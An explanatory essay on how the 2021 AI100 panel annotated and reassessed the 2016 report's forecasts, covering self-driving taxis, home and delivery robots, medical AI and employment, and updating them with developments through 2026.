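# How the 2021 AI100 panel reassessed the predictions of the 2016 report

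## How did the 2021 panel look back at the 2016 report?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that publishes an expert report on AI and its effects on people and society about every five years, and plans to continue for at least a century. The first report, published in September 2016, described how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. A new panel wrote the second report, published in September 2021, and also commented on the first one phrase by phrase. It was early to judge the 2016 predictions, since nine of the fourteen years remained, but some already looked doubtful.

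AI100 grew out of a smaller study in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a group of experts study the long-term future of the field. They met at the Asilomar conference center in California to compare their conclusions. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of the questions were too large for a single study, and proposed a program that would return to them for a hundred years. Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014. Horvitz's memo describes the process AI100 still follows, in which a Standing Committee with rotating members recruits a Study Panel every five years, and the panel spends about a year on its report. The memo also lists topics for study, including how well people had predicted advances in AI, so reviewing past predictions was part of the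 program from the start.

For the first report, the committee recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair a panel of 17. Most members were AI researchers from universities and companies, with some scholars of law, policy and economics. Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015), in *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, asked them to identify possible advances over the next 15 years and their influence on daily life, and warned that surprises were likely. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each, the panel reviewed the previous 15 years and looked 15 years ahead. The committee had narrowed the subject to a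 North American city because cities around the world differ too much for one panel to cover, and this focus excluded military uses. The report's preface expresses the hope that it will be useful for both its "failures and successes" in predicting where AI would go.

### The 2021 charge

The committee prepared the second report differently. It had grown from seven members in 2016 to 13 by 2021, with more expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and Stone now chaired it. According to the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee responded to feedback on the first report by funding two workshops in 2019, chosen from more than 100 submissions. One dealt with AI predictions about people in settings such as lending, and the other with AI in caring for others. The committee then recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair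 another panel of 17, which started in the fall of 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. The new panel studied the effects of AI on people and societies worldwide, a much wider subject than the first report's focus on one kind of city.

The charge contained 14 questions. Two came from the workshops. The other 12 are "standing questions" on topics such as AI's most important advances, its most pressing dangers and the prospects for more general AI. The committee wanted later panels to answer the same questions because, as Horvitz reasoned, a line needs at least two points. The third panel did so in its November 2026 report, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The charge also included a separate request that the 2021 panel reflect on the first report and describe what had changed and what had stayed the same.

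The panel assessed the 2016 forecasts mainly in an appendix, which takes up the last eight pages of its 82-page report. None of the 14 questions is about how those forecasts fared.

### How the annotations work

The appendix *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) was meant to mark places where comparing the two reports was illuminating. Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the only person to sit on both panels, led the work.

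The annotators went through the 2016 report in page order. They quoted a phrase, or sometimes a single word, under its page number and wrote a comment ranging from a few words to a long paragraph. Where the 2021 report covers the same matter, they usually added a pointer to the relevant section. For example, page 6 of the 2016 report mentions technology companies that "spend heavily" to explore AI applications. The annotators quoted those two words, pointed to the 2021 section on the roles of academia and industry, and commented that the trend had continued and even accelerated. In the online edition, the comments appear as hover text over the original.

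A count of the appendix gives 73 annotations, 45 of them with at least one pointer. Two of the 73, both on page 37 and both about policing and security, are the same paragraph printed twice with trivial differences. The annotations fall very unevenly across the 2016 text:

| Part of the 2016 report | Starts on page | Annotations | With a pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface, summary and overview | 1 | 30 | 22 |
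| Definitions and research trends | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Introduction to the eight domains | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Transportation | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Home and service robots | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthcare | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| Education | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-resource communities | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Public safety and security | 36 | 5 | 3 |
| Employment and workplace | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Entertainment | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Public policy | 42 | 6 | 2 |
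| Total | | 73 | 45 |

More than 40 percent of the comments are on the first eleven pages, where the 2016 panel summarized its report and wrote most loosely. Transportation was the only domain chapter to get sustained attention. None of its nine comments has pointers, and several rely instead on news reports and other outside material, which makes them easier to check than most of the others.

Perhaps twenty of the 73 annotations are about how a 2016 expectation was faring, depending on how loosely one reads "expectation". Many of the others have nothing to do with forecasts. The one on the phrase "Artificial intelligence is" contains a different definition of the field. Others mention that both panels had 17 members, or who attended the Asilomar meeting. The comment on Uber and Lyft is that ride-hailing relies on AI techniques, even if few people think of it that way. The only comment on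 the 2016 report's three general policy recommendations is "These remain great suggestions." Another group concerns changes of tone. For example, trust was central to the 2016 report and much less prominent in 2021, which the annotators attribute partly to a growing view that developers should involve the people a system affects from the start, rather than win them over afterwards.

The annotators gave no grades, probabilities, or overall score. Their comments fit fairly well under three labels, though they did not use these labels themselves. A 2016 statement is *on track* if the panel described the development as having arrived or as moving in the predicted direction. It is *delayed* if the panel still expected the development, but later than the 2016 wording implied. It is *mistaken* if the panel rejected the statement or its premise, or if a stated date had passed without the predicted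 result. The self-driving forecast dated "by 2020", which the annotators called overly optimistic, therefore counts as mistaken, even though the technology was only late. In some comments, the annotators praised one half of a sentence and doubted the other, so any label for those sentences is a judgment call.

### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Much of the difficulty comes from the 2016 report's wording. The first panel wrote that AI applications "could improve health outcomes" for millions of people in the coming years, and hardly anything that happened by 2021 could have refuted that. It also wrote that if society approached AI with a more open mind, the technology "could profoundly transform society for the better in the coming decades". This second forecast depends on a condition, is hedged with "could", and looks decades ahead. The annotators disputed the condition, which was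 reasonable but left the forecast itself untested. They were less sanguine about open-mindedness because an attitude of building first and checking later had led to harm for vulnerable people.

The 2021 panel did not always give a definite assessment of the 2016 report's firmer predictions. The 2016 overview predicted that a shift toward self-driving vehicles would make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete within fifteen years, which is among the report's boldest and most clearly dated claims. In its annotation on that sentence, the panel warned against seeing AI as a panacea but did not say whether it still expected parking problems to disappear by 2030.

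The panel also chose phrases to discuss because it found them illuminating, without first listing all the 2016 forecasts. A success rate calculated from the annotations would therefore reflect the annotators' interests as much as the first panel's foresight. A forecast that drew no comment may have been right, wrong or just uninteresting.

The verdicts are also limited by timing. Only five of the fourteen years had passed, so the annotators could mostly judge the direction and speed of progress. Only the few forecasts with early dates could already have failed outright.

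Some of the people who wrote or oversaw the 2021 report had also worked on the 2016 one. Stone chaired the first panel and then the committee that oversaw the second. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on the 2016 panel, also sat on that committee, and Shah, who led the 2021 commentary on the 2016 report, had helped to write that report. The 2021 acknowledgments thank the committee for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices" and credit Stone with finding ways through the panel's disagreements. In an announcement from Brown University (2021), Stone praised the new report for linking closely to the old one. This overlap does not prove that anyone softened a verdict, and the blunt comments on self-driving cars suggest that the 2016 panel did not get special protection. Still, an outside reviewer would have been better placed to say that a whole chapter had missed the point.

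The format still has advantages. Each comment is tied to the original words, so readers can check whether the annotators interpreted them fairly. This is easy in the online edition, but in print readers must find the page to make sense of quotations like "suddenly" or "how much better". Annotations can also give partial credit, which a hit-or-miss grade cannot. On the difficulty of building reliable hardware, for instance, the annotators wrote that progress toward fully autonomous vehicles had disappointed some people but that the 2016 panel had foreseen the obstacles.

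For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field run by investors, grades its own past predictions as hits, partials or misses. Most predict specific events within twelve months, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a dollar threshold being crossed. Of 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for partials. These grades are no more independent than AI100's self-assessment, but readers can check them by looking up the events.

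To score the 2016 report this way, someone would have had to list every forecast before judging any of them, and then make each one precise enough to test. For "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", they would have had to choose a year for "soon", a share of trips for "commonplace" and a list of cities in which to measure it. They would also have had to assign probabilities to words like "likely" and "could". Ideally, this would have been done in 2016, because anyone setting the thresholds in 2021 would already have known roughly how self-driving cars were doing, and could have made the first panel look good or bad by changing a threshold.

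A forecast whose date has not yet arrived can be scored for pace only if the forecaster gave a curve of expected progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* does this for a scenario of very fast AI progress. On one measure, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete reliably, the group found progress running at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally displayed, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of another curve from its model of April 2025. People can still disagree when forecasts are scored explicitly, but the scoring makes clear what they disagree about. The 2016 panel gave no such curve for its statements about city life.

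### What the panel left out

In its annotation on the list of eight domains, AI100 also acknowledges that the second report covers *advances* in only three of them: transportation, home and service robots, and healthcare. The report discusses education mainly in terms of the need to educate people about AI, rather than the AI tutors and personalized teaching that the 2016 panel had in mind. It treats low-resource communities, public safety and entertainment (now largely social networks) mostly as areas of concern, and covers employment only where it bears on economics. It also adds some discussion of finance and recommendation systems, which were not among the eight domains.

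The annotations have similar gaps. The chapter on low-resource communities has no annotations. The education chapter has one, a suggestion that students might learn from ready-made videos and use AI to find the right one. The idea is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the personalized teaching forecast in 2016 was arriving.

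## What did the panel say about self-driving cars and robots?

The first panel had written about transportation, the domain that drew the most annotations, with unusual confidence. There was some basis for this. In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA held its first "grand challenge" for driverless vehicles in the desert, and no team finished. By 2016, test cars from Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, had logged 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had added partial self-driving to its customers' cars through a software update. The forecasts that AI100 published that year varied a good deal in strength:

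| 2016 statement | How firmly the panel put it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" | No hedge, but no date for "soon" |
| Its arrival may be so sudden that it surprises the public | "May", and only once the hardware is safe and robust enough |
| City-dwellers will own fewer cars and live further from work | "Will", assuming that cars become better drivers than people |
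| Self-driving cars and ride services may remove the need to own a car | "May" |
| Wide adoption of self-driving cars by 2020 | Attributed to "a recent report" |
| Flying quadcopters will not be a common means of transport by 2030 | The panel "doesn't expect" it |

### The forecast for 2020

In their bluntest comment, the annotators called the forecast for 2020 "overly optimistic, in retrospect", and they were plainly right. The forecast was the clearest error that the 2021 panel named in the chapter, but the annotators did not mention that the first panel had borrowed it. A footnote gives the source as a Business Insider article by John Greenough, headlined "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020".

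The first panel still deserves some of the blame. It repeated the date without comment, and in the next paragraph it worked out what would follow if adoption came that quickly. It also made the forecast sound bigger than the headline did. Few people would call ten million cars wide adoption, since they would be less than 4 percent of the roughly 260 million in the United States.

Such optimism was common at the time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the 2016 panel, publishes a yearly review of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) revisited 20 forecasts about self-driving by major executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none had come true, even late. He does not count a car as driverless if it needs remote human help, but the forecasts would have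 missed their dates under a looser standard too.

### Why full autonomy was late

The 2021 panel wrote in the main text of its report that the optimistic predictions of rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize". The panel explained that cars need exceptional levels of safety in complex physical environments, which made the problem harder and more expensive than people had anticipated. Driverless cars were operating in a few places by then. The panel named Phoenix, where the roads and weather are unusually easy, and an area outside Beijing, where 5G connections let remote drivers take over if necessary.

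The annotators added an example from a newspaper story, about a free shuttle pilot in Providence, Rhode Island, to the first panel's remark that nobody yet knew how much better self-driving cars would have to become before the public broadly accepted them. Human attendants often took over the driving, especially for left turns in traffic, and drizzle or a hardware failure could leave the shuttle unable to sense its surroundings. The annotators concluded that the threshold for acceptance may be much further away than people had believed in 2016. The example doesn't really support that conclusion, because the shuttle's failures are little evidence of how well a self-driving car would have to perform for people to accept it. It was also only one pilot, and driverless cars were already working in Phoenix at the time.

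Driver assistance, features that help a human driver who remains responsible, was going better. The 2016 panel had said that these features had been gradually entering cars since 2003, starting with parking aids. The annotators agreed, and cited an explainer of driver-assistance jargon on the website GreenCars, which reported that blind-spot detection was available in 30% of new cars in 2016 and 90% in 2021. "Available" may include cars on which the feature is an optional extra, so the share of new cars that actually had it could have been lower. The increase continues a trend the 2016 panel had described, but does not test its forecasts of full autonomy.

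The first panel had been more cautious about cars that drive themselves while a human supervises. It doubted that this approach was sustainable, because drivers who trust the car pay less attention to the road and are less reliable when the car most needs them. It pointed to a fatal crash that happened shortly before the report came out. The annotators thought later events had borne this out. By their count, three Tesla drivers had died while using the company's Autopilot system since 2016, all in collisions that an alert driver could easily have seen coming but the car's system could not easily detect. They linked to a *New York Times* article from June 2021. The circumstances fit the first panel's reasoning, but the count can't show whether supervised self-driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because it covers only drivers and the annotators did not say how many miles people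 had driven with Autopilot on.

### Sudden or gradual?

The annotators gave their revised outlook in a comment on the word "suddenly". They expected companies to introduce monitored self-driving taxis and commercial delivery vehicles gradually, in different cities and at different scales, and to learn from each rollout. They likened the change to the slow switch to flat-screen televisions rather than the rapid switch to smartphones.

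The two panels disagreed less here than the single quoted word suggests. The 2016 panel wrote that the change might come suddenly *once* the hardware was safe and robust, and in 2021 it still was not. They differed on what would happen after that. The 2016 panel thought a car that worked would spread quickly, while the 2021 panel expected companies to have to prove it again in one city after another. Neither gave numbers, so it is hard to say how fast adoption would have to be to count against the flat-screen comparison.

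The annotators applied Amara's Law to the idea that people may no longer need to own a car. The law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The annotators therefore expected the effects on car ownership to come well in the future but thought they could be significant. On this reading, the forecast is delayed rather than mistaken. The forecast also becomes very hard to refute, because the law does not specify when the long run begins, and a technology that will never deliver looks the same in its early years as one that is slow to develop.

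Brooks co-wrote the 2016 report but, on January 1, 2018, sixteen months after it appeared, published a list of dated predictions with a much slower schedule. In their comment on "will soon be commonplace," the annotators quoted the list's prediction that AI-driven taxi services would appear in 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028. They noted that this could still fall within the first report's horizon of 2030.

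The original wording, which Brooks reprinted in January 2026, is narrower. It concerns the 100 biggest *US* cities and a service with designated pick-up and drop-off points, something like bus stops. It also gives 2028 only as the earliest date, so Brooks did not predict that 50 cities would have the service that year, or by 2030. Brooks's earliest date for a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even in a limited part of one city, was 2032. The annotators left that prediction out, although it contrasts more sharply with "soon".

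It has also fared worse. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of the prediction, but did not concede the point because humans help the cars remotely and pick-up is less flexible than with a human driver. The 50-city prediction has done better. In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreed to count services with remote helpers for this purpose and declared the prediction correct 18 months early. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025, and Brooks expected ten by the end of 2026 and considered a fivefold increase in 2027 out of the question. Brooks thus relaxed the strict definition only where doing so did not make a prediction wrong. Waymo passed ten cities within weeks, so the 50-city forecast still looks safe, but by a smaller margin than Brooks assumed.

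### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo operated in three US cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end. In September 2026 it began offering rides to customers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas at about the same time. Waymo usually admits riders in a new city gradually from a waiting list. By October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car. Later that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage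 in 5 cities*.

The best figures on rides come from California, where companies must report to the state's utilities regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far in the state, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 rides a day, but only about one a month for every 25 Californians, in the state where the service is most established. A visitor to San Francisco might well call driverless taxis commonplace, but the "typical North American city" that the 2016 panel was writing about has none.

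Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. In its transportation chapter, the 2016 panel had written that total car use was hard to predict, because empty trips and people's willingness to travel further might increase it, while shared cars might reduce it. That chapter was more careful than the report's overview, where traffic jams become obsolete. Taxis with human drivers also drive around empty, so the Waymo figure alone doesn't show that driverless cars have made traffic worse, but it doesn't support the overview either.

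Safety is harder to judge from the public record of incidents. Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, stopped operating in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and GM closed it down in December 2024. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo paused the service. In May 2026 the company pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. This record shows specific weaknesses but omits uneventful driving. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had covered more than 300 million autonomous miles by October 2026. That is about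 200 times the total that impressed the first panel. Testing whether cars have become better drivers than people would require comparing crash rates on similar roads.

The power cut also showed how much the service depends on people. Waymo's remote staff do not steer, but they can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need such help. The 2016 panel called Google's cars "completely autonomous", with no need for human input, which was an overstatement and would still be one ten years later. Later in the chapter, the panel more accurately expected humans to become partners to self-driving cars, sometimes from a distance. It was also right that on-demand ride services would be a major force behind the technology. In Austin and Atlanta, for example, people order a Waymo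 through the Uber app.

The 2021 panel had said self-driving would be an expensive problem, and the business is still expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. A company losing money at this rate needs patient investors to keep adding cities. Brooks thinks driverless taxis in the US would stall for years if Waymo and Zoox, its smaller competitor owned by Amazon, both failed.

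The change has been "gradual" so far. Five years after the second report, Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the US, operates in 14 cities. It entered them in stages and with human monitoring, much as the annotators described. But its expansion has sped up, from five cities to 14 in about eight months, and if it grew by the same proportion over another year, it would be in roughly 40. People in 2030 could then reasonably remember the change as sudden, and the first panel's conditional sentence would look better than it did in 2021. The forecasts about car ownership and where people live remain untested, since ride counts don't show whether anyone has given up a car.

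### Delivery and home robots

The first panel was more restrained about robots. It predicted that special-purpose machines would deliver packages, clean offices and enhance security, but expected technical limits and the cost of reliable mechanical parts to confine them to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. It went further only in the executive summary, which predicted robots that could climb the stairs to a customer's front door. In homes, the panel found that the robot vacuum cleaner had succeeded, with sixteen million Roombas deployed worldwide, but that the many other applications people had expected "have not materialized". It thought cheaper chips and sensors, and learning from data gathered in many homes, would improve home robots by 2030. It added that research on robot arms might become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025".

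The annotators noted that the missing applications were still missing as of 2021. This confirmed the first panel's observation about the past but did not settle whether its hopes for 2030 would be met. The annotators also explained that so many startups were building robots to talk to people because social interaction is easier to fake than picking things up. They did not comment on the 2025 date.

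The second panel saw more progress outside the home. Robot arms with deep-learning vision could pick up randomly placed, overlapping objects fast enough for practical use, and the four-legged robot Spot was carrying light materials on construction sites. The pandemic gave companies a reason to try delivery robots, some of which carried books and food around controlled campuses. But the panel noted that most types of robots had not left the laboratory, and that delivery robots were still prone to mistakes, especially in unmapped places.

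By mid-2026, according to Brooks, robot vacuum cleaners were still far ahead of all other home robots. A company Brooks co-founded had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any US home, with its steps and clutter. Nor had Brooks seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel the last ten yards from a van into a house, which is close to what the 2016 executive summary predicted. Food delivery robots do operate on streets, but each delivery needs someone to load the food, a customer to take it out and a remote operator in case of trouble. Brooks's account is not neutral, since Brooks has a company that makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories and openly criticizes the current hype about humanoid robots. But it matches the first panel's expectation that robots would have narrow uses, and it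 suggests that "around 2025" was too early for capable robot arms in ordinary homes.

The first panel's transportation chapter was not entirely consistent about flying vehicles. The panel wrote at the start that changes by 2030 were likely to include them, and at the end that it did not expect them to become common. The second prediction has been more accurate so far. Brooks found no electric air taxis in commercial service in mid-2026. One company was selling a single-seat model that takes many days of training to fly, and its chief executive told Brooks in March that it had sold six, at four million dollars each.

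## What did the panel say about healthcare and jobs?

The 2016 panel hedged more in its chapters on healthcare and employment than in the one on transportation, and the 2021 panel mostly shared its outlook. Both chapters mention radiologists. The 2016 panel expected that they would still have to look at scans in 2030, but also listed them among the workers AI might affect.

### What the first panel expected in medicine

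The 2016 report made nearly every medical forecast conditional. AI could improve the health of millions of people, but "only if" doctors, nurses and patients trusted it, and if policy, regulatory and commercial obstacles went away. The 2016 panel thought institutions were holding the technology back. US privacy law kept patient records from software that could use them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve diagnostic programs. A few companies controlled the market for electronic health records, and their products showed annoying pop-ups that doctors routinely dismissed.

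| 2016 forecast | Condition or limit |
|---|---|
| Doctors supervise software that matches symptoms to diseases | Sufficient data and well-targeted systems |
| Software finds "patients like mine" to guide treatment | Legal barriers to sharing patient data |
| Software sorts scans or gives a second check | Probably no fully automated radiology within 15 years |
| Smart devices help old people cook, dress and use the toilet | For dressing and toileting, much better robot hands and arms |

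The forecast about scans was the most precise. The panel explained that recognizing a liver in an image is easy compared with judging whether a slightly darker smudge on it might be a tumor. Strict rules govern such judgments, and the software saves a hospital little if a radiologist has to look at the scan anyway. The panel still thought that using software to sort scans and provide second checks would likely make imaging faster and more cost-effective.

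The 2016 report acknowledged that little had happened in elder care over the previous 15 years, despite the obvious need. But it predicted that the number of elderly Americans would grow by more than half in the next 15. It also said that people then around fifty would accept technology more readily in old age, because they were much more comfortable with it than seventy-year-olds were. It predicted an "explosion" of low-cost sensors, along with better hearing aids, intelligent walkers and exoskeletons. The executive summary left out most of the caveats and said that a substantial increase in physical assistance for elder care "can be expected".

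### What the second panel found

Littman and colleagues wrote that broader adoption and new routes to deployment had "indeed accelerated healthcare applications of AI". They were commenting on a sentence in which the 2016 panel recommended incentives for sharing data and the removal of obstacles, but they did not say whether either had happened.

The main text of the 2021 report lists commercial tools that identify eye and skin disorders, detect cancers or count dividing cells in a tissue sample. Major health-record platforms included programs that predict when a patient is about to get worse, and some hospitals used AI to estimate how long operations would take. Yet the panel also wrote that "current penetration is relatively low". This is compatible with the annotation, because use can grow quickly from almost nothing, but the annotation alone gives a rosier picture. The panel gave no figures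 for how many hospitals used these tools or whether patients were better off.

The annotators added a problem the first panel had not mentioned. A neural network starts training with random values for its internal settings and adjusts them to fit the data. If engineers train the same network twice on the same images, but from different random values, they can get two versions that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about an individual patient. One might diagnose pneumonia and the other an enlarged heart. The annotators thought this arguably violates medical ethics, since the diagnosis then depends partly on chance. Average accuracy, the usual measure of such systems, does not reveal these disagreements.

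The panel also warned that many predictors fail on patients unlike those in their training data. Companies prefer to build one system and sell it to many hospitals, but a predictor learns a hospital's habits as well as biology. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried, the order itself is a sign of danger there, but not at a hospital that gives everyone the test. Accuracy can also decline at a single hospital as its practices change. Staff are poorly equipped to monitor this, and the panel saw them alternate between ignoring the software and trusting it when it was wrong. This complicates the first panel's condition about trust, because more trust helps patients only when the system is reliable.

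The panel's most detailed example of harm was an algorithm from the health-services company Optum, which helped decide which patients should get extra medical care. Its designers excluded race from the data, but they used each patient's predicted future cost to the healthcare system as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same medical needs. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, which made the Black patients less likely to be offered help. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed this, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The case became public in 2019, after the first report, and involved the kind of targeted care that the first panel had looked forward to.

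The annotators judged that physical assistance for elder care had progressed slowly but was still promising, so the forecast counts as delayed under the labels used here. They were also less comfortable with information sharing than the first panel, which had hoped it would keep distant families in touch, perhaps with reminders to "call home". By 2021, a companion robot called ElliQ let relatives check on an old person through a camera and activity sensors, and the second panel asked whether the old person had truly consented.

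The panel also questioned whether more technology was the right goal. It cited expected shortages of 370,000 care workers in Japan by 2025 and four million in the European Union by 2030, but argued that the causes were largely low pay and low status. It wanted money spent on better human care, and it wanted care technologies to require regulatory approval before reaching the market. The 2016 panel had treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to remove, so someone who shared the 2021 panel's view might welcome slow adoption.

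### Medical AI since the second report

One obstacle the first panel identified, regulatory approval, has become much smaller. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. But authorization does not mean that doctors use a device. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two uses of AI with more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes. Hospitals cannot bill separately for much of their imaging software, so claims understate its use, and the data are now three years old. Still, they suggest that the second panel's description of AI use as "relatively low" remained fair for some time.

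The best test of the imaging forecast is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not necessarily an improvement. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group, so the lighter workload had not led radiologists to miss a larger number of dangerous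 cancers.

This is very close to what the 2016 panel forecast, with software sorting the images and a human still reading each one. But the savings may not carry over to a typical North American city. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

AI has not reduced the demand for radiologists. Mousa (2025) reported in *The algorithm will see you now* that US programs offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, while vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. The first panel's caution about full automation has held up well. Its separate suggestion that AI might affect radiologists' jobs is harder to assess, because "affected" could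 mean either that their daily work changed or that they lost their jobs.

### The 2016 forecasts about work

Radiology fits the first panel's general view that AI would replace tasks before jobs in many fields and would create some new kinds of work. The panel expected the change to be gradual. For example, software had already taken over parts of what first-year lawyers did, but most of a lawyer's job was not yet automated. The panel was bolder about taxi and truck drivers, saying that AI was "poised to replace" them.

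The panel was much more pessimistic about the long run, though it gave no dates. It compared office workers to the factory workers who had lost well-paid jobs to automation, and thought that an even larger share of the workforce might lose "cognitive" jobs. A majority of citizens might no longer earn enough for an acceptable standard of living. Without new policies, the gains might go to a small group at the top, so the panel suggested that governments might eventually need to provide better social services or a guaranteed basic income.

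### Whose worries were premature?

In their comment on the passage about drivers, Littman and colleagues wrote that the second panel viewed the 2016 report's concerns about widespread disruption of the global labor market as "premature, although still worthy of attention". But in the main text, AI100 attributed the premature worries to "citizens, journalists and policymakers". The first panel is not on that list and had argued against the most extreme of these fears. It wrote that AI was "highly unlikely" to replace all human jobs within a generation, and it described the main challenge in this field as overcoming people's fears of being marginalized. In the comment, Littman and colleagues therefore blamed the first panel for a mistake that the main text attributes to public debate.

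The first panel does deserve some of the criticism. One can reject the extreme scenario of AI replacing every job and still expect a great deal of disruption. The executive summary said that many developments before 2030 "will spur disruptions" in how AI augments or replaces human labor, and the passage about drivers looked too early by 2021 because self-driving cars were late. But five years is too short a time to show that a warning about the long run was premature. Two other annotations are more careful. One says that large-scale disruption was not yet evident and would likely take many years, "if it happens at all". The other says that the concern remains, although employment was high just before the pandemic.

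By 2021, change was gradual, as forecast, but the predicted effect on drivers was delayed. The forecast of large long-run job losses had not yet been tested.

### How strong was the 2021 evidence?

The second panel relied mostly on data for the whole economy. After the recession of 2008 and 2009, jobs returned slowly while AI was advancing quickly, and many people connected the two. The panel pointed out that if machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, each remaining worker should have been producing much more. But productivity grew exceptionally slowly in the 2010s. Output was also growing slowly, which suggests that employers held back on hiring because business was weak. By early 2020, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was the highest since 2001.

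AI was also still a small part of the economy. Even in the industries and US states where AI jobs were most common, they made up only one to three percent of job postings. The panel called job postings an imperfect proxy, and they are an especially poor guide to job losses because they count openings for people who work on AI rather than jobs that AI has made unnecessary. Companies around the world invested $68 billion in AI in 2020, compared with almost $4 trillion of total private investment in the United States alone.

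The panel gave similar reasons for thinking that AI had contributed very little to inequality. Most of the increase in many countries, which arguably began in the 1980s, came before companies made much use of AI. Technologies other than AI can also destroy jobs, as camera phones did at the photography company Kodak. But the panel acknowledged that companies might use AI to shift income from workers to owners without raising productivity, so slow productivity growth could not rule out this harm to workers. The panel saw no evidence of such a shift in 2021 but thought it worth watching.

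All of this is good evidence that AI had not yet disrupted the labor market, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030, because a technology that few employers use cannot have large effects yet. The panel recognized this. It noted that electricity and early information technology took decades to show up in economic statistics, and wrote that technology might eventually cause mass unemployment. It also gave reasons for optimism, such as aging populations, which might leave employers short of workers anyway.

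Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), a news report on the second panel's work, said wide-scale job loss would require AI "far more capable" than anything developed by then. ChatGPT came out 14 months later, and companies began to use AI for writing, programming and customer service.

### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

The small figures from 2021 are now out of date. US investment in AI reached $285.88 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), part of an annual series that began as an AI100 project. That is more than four times the figure for worldwide corporate investment in 2020, although the two measures differ. The United Nations University's summary of the index reported that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in some form. Few of them yet used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

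UNU also reported that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024, and that a third of surveyed employers expected to cut staff in the coming year. The fall in employment does not by itself show that AI was the cause, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and higher interest rates then made them more careful with money.

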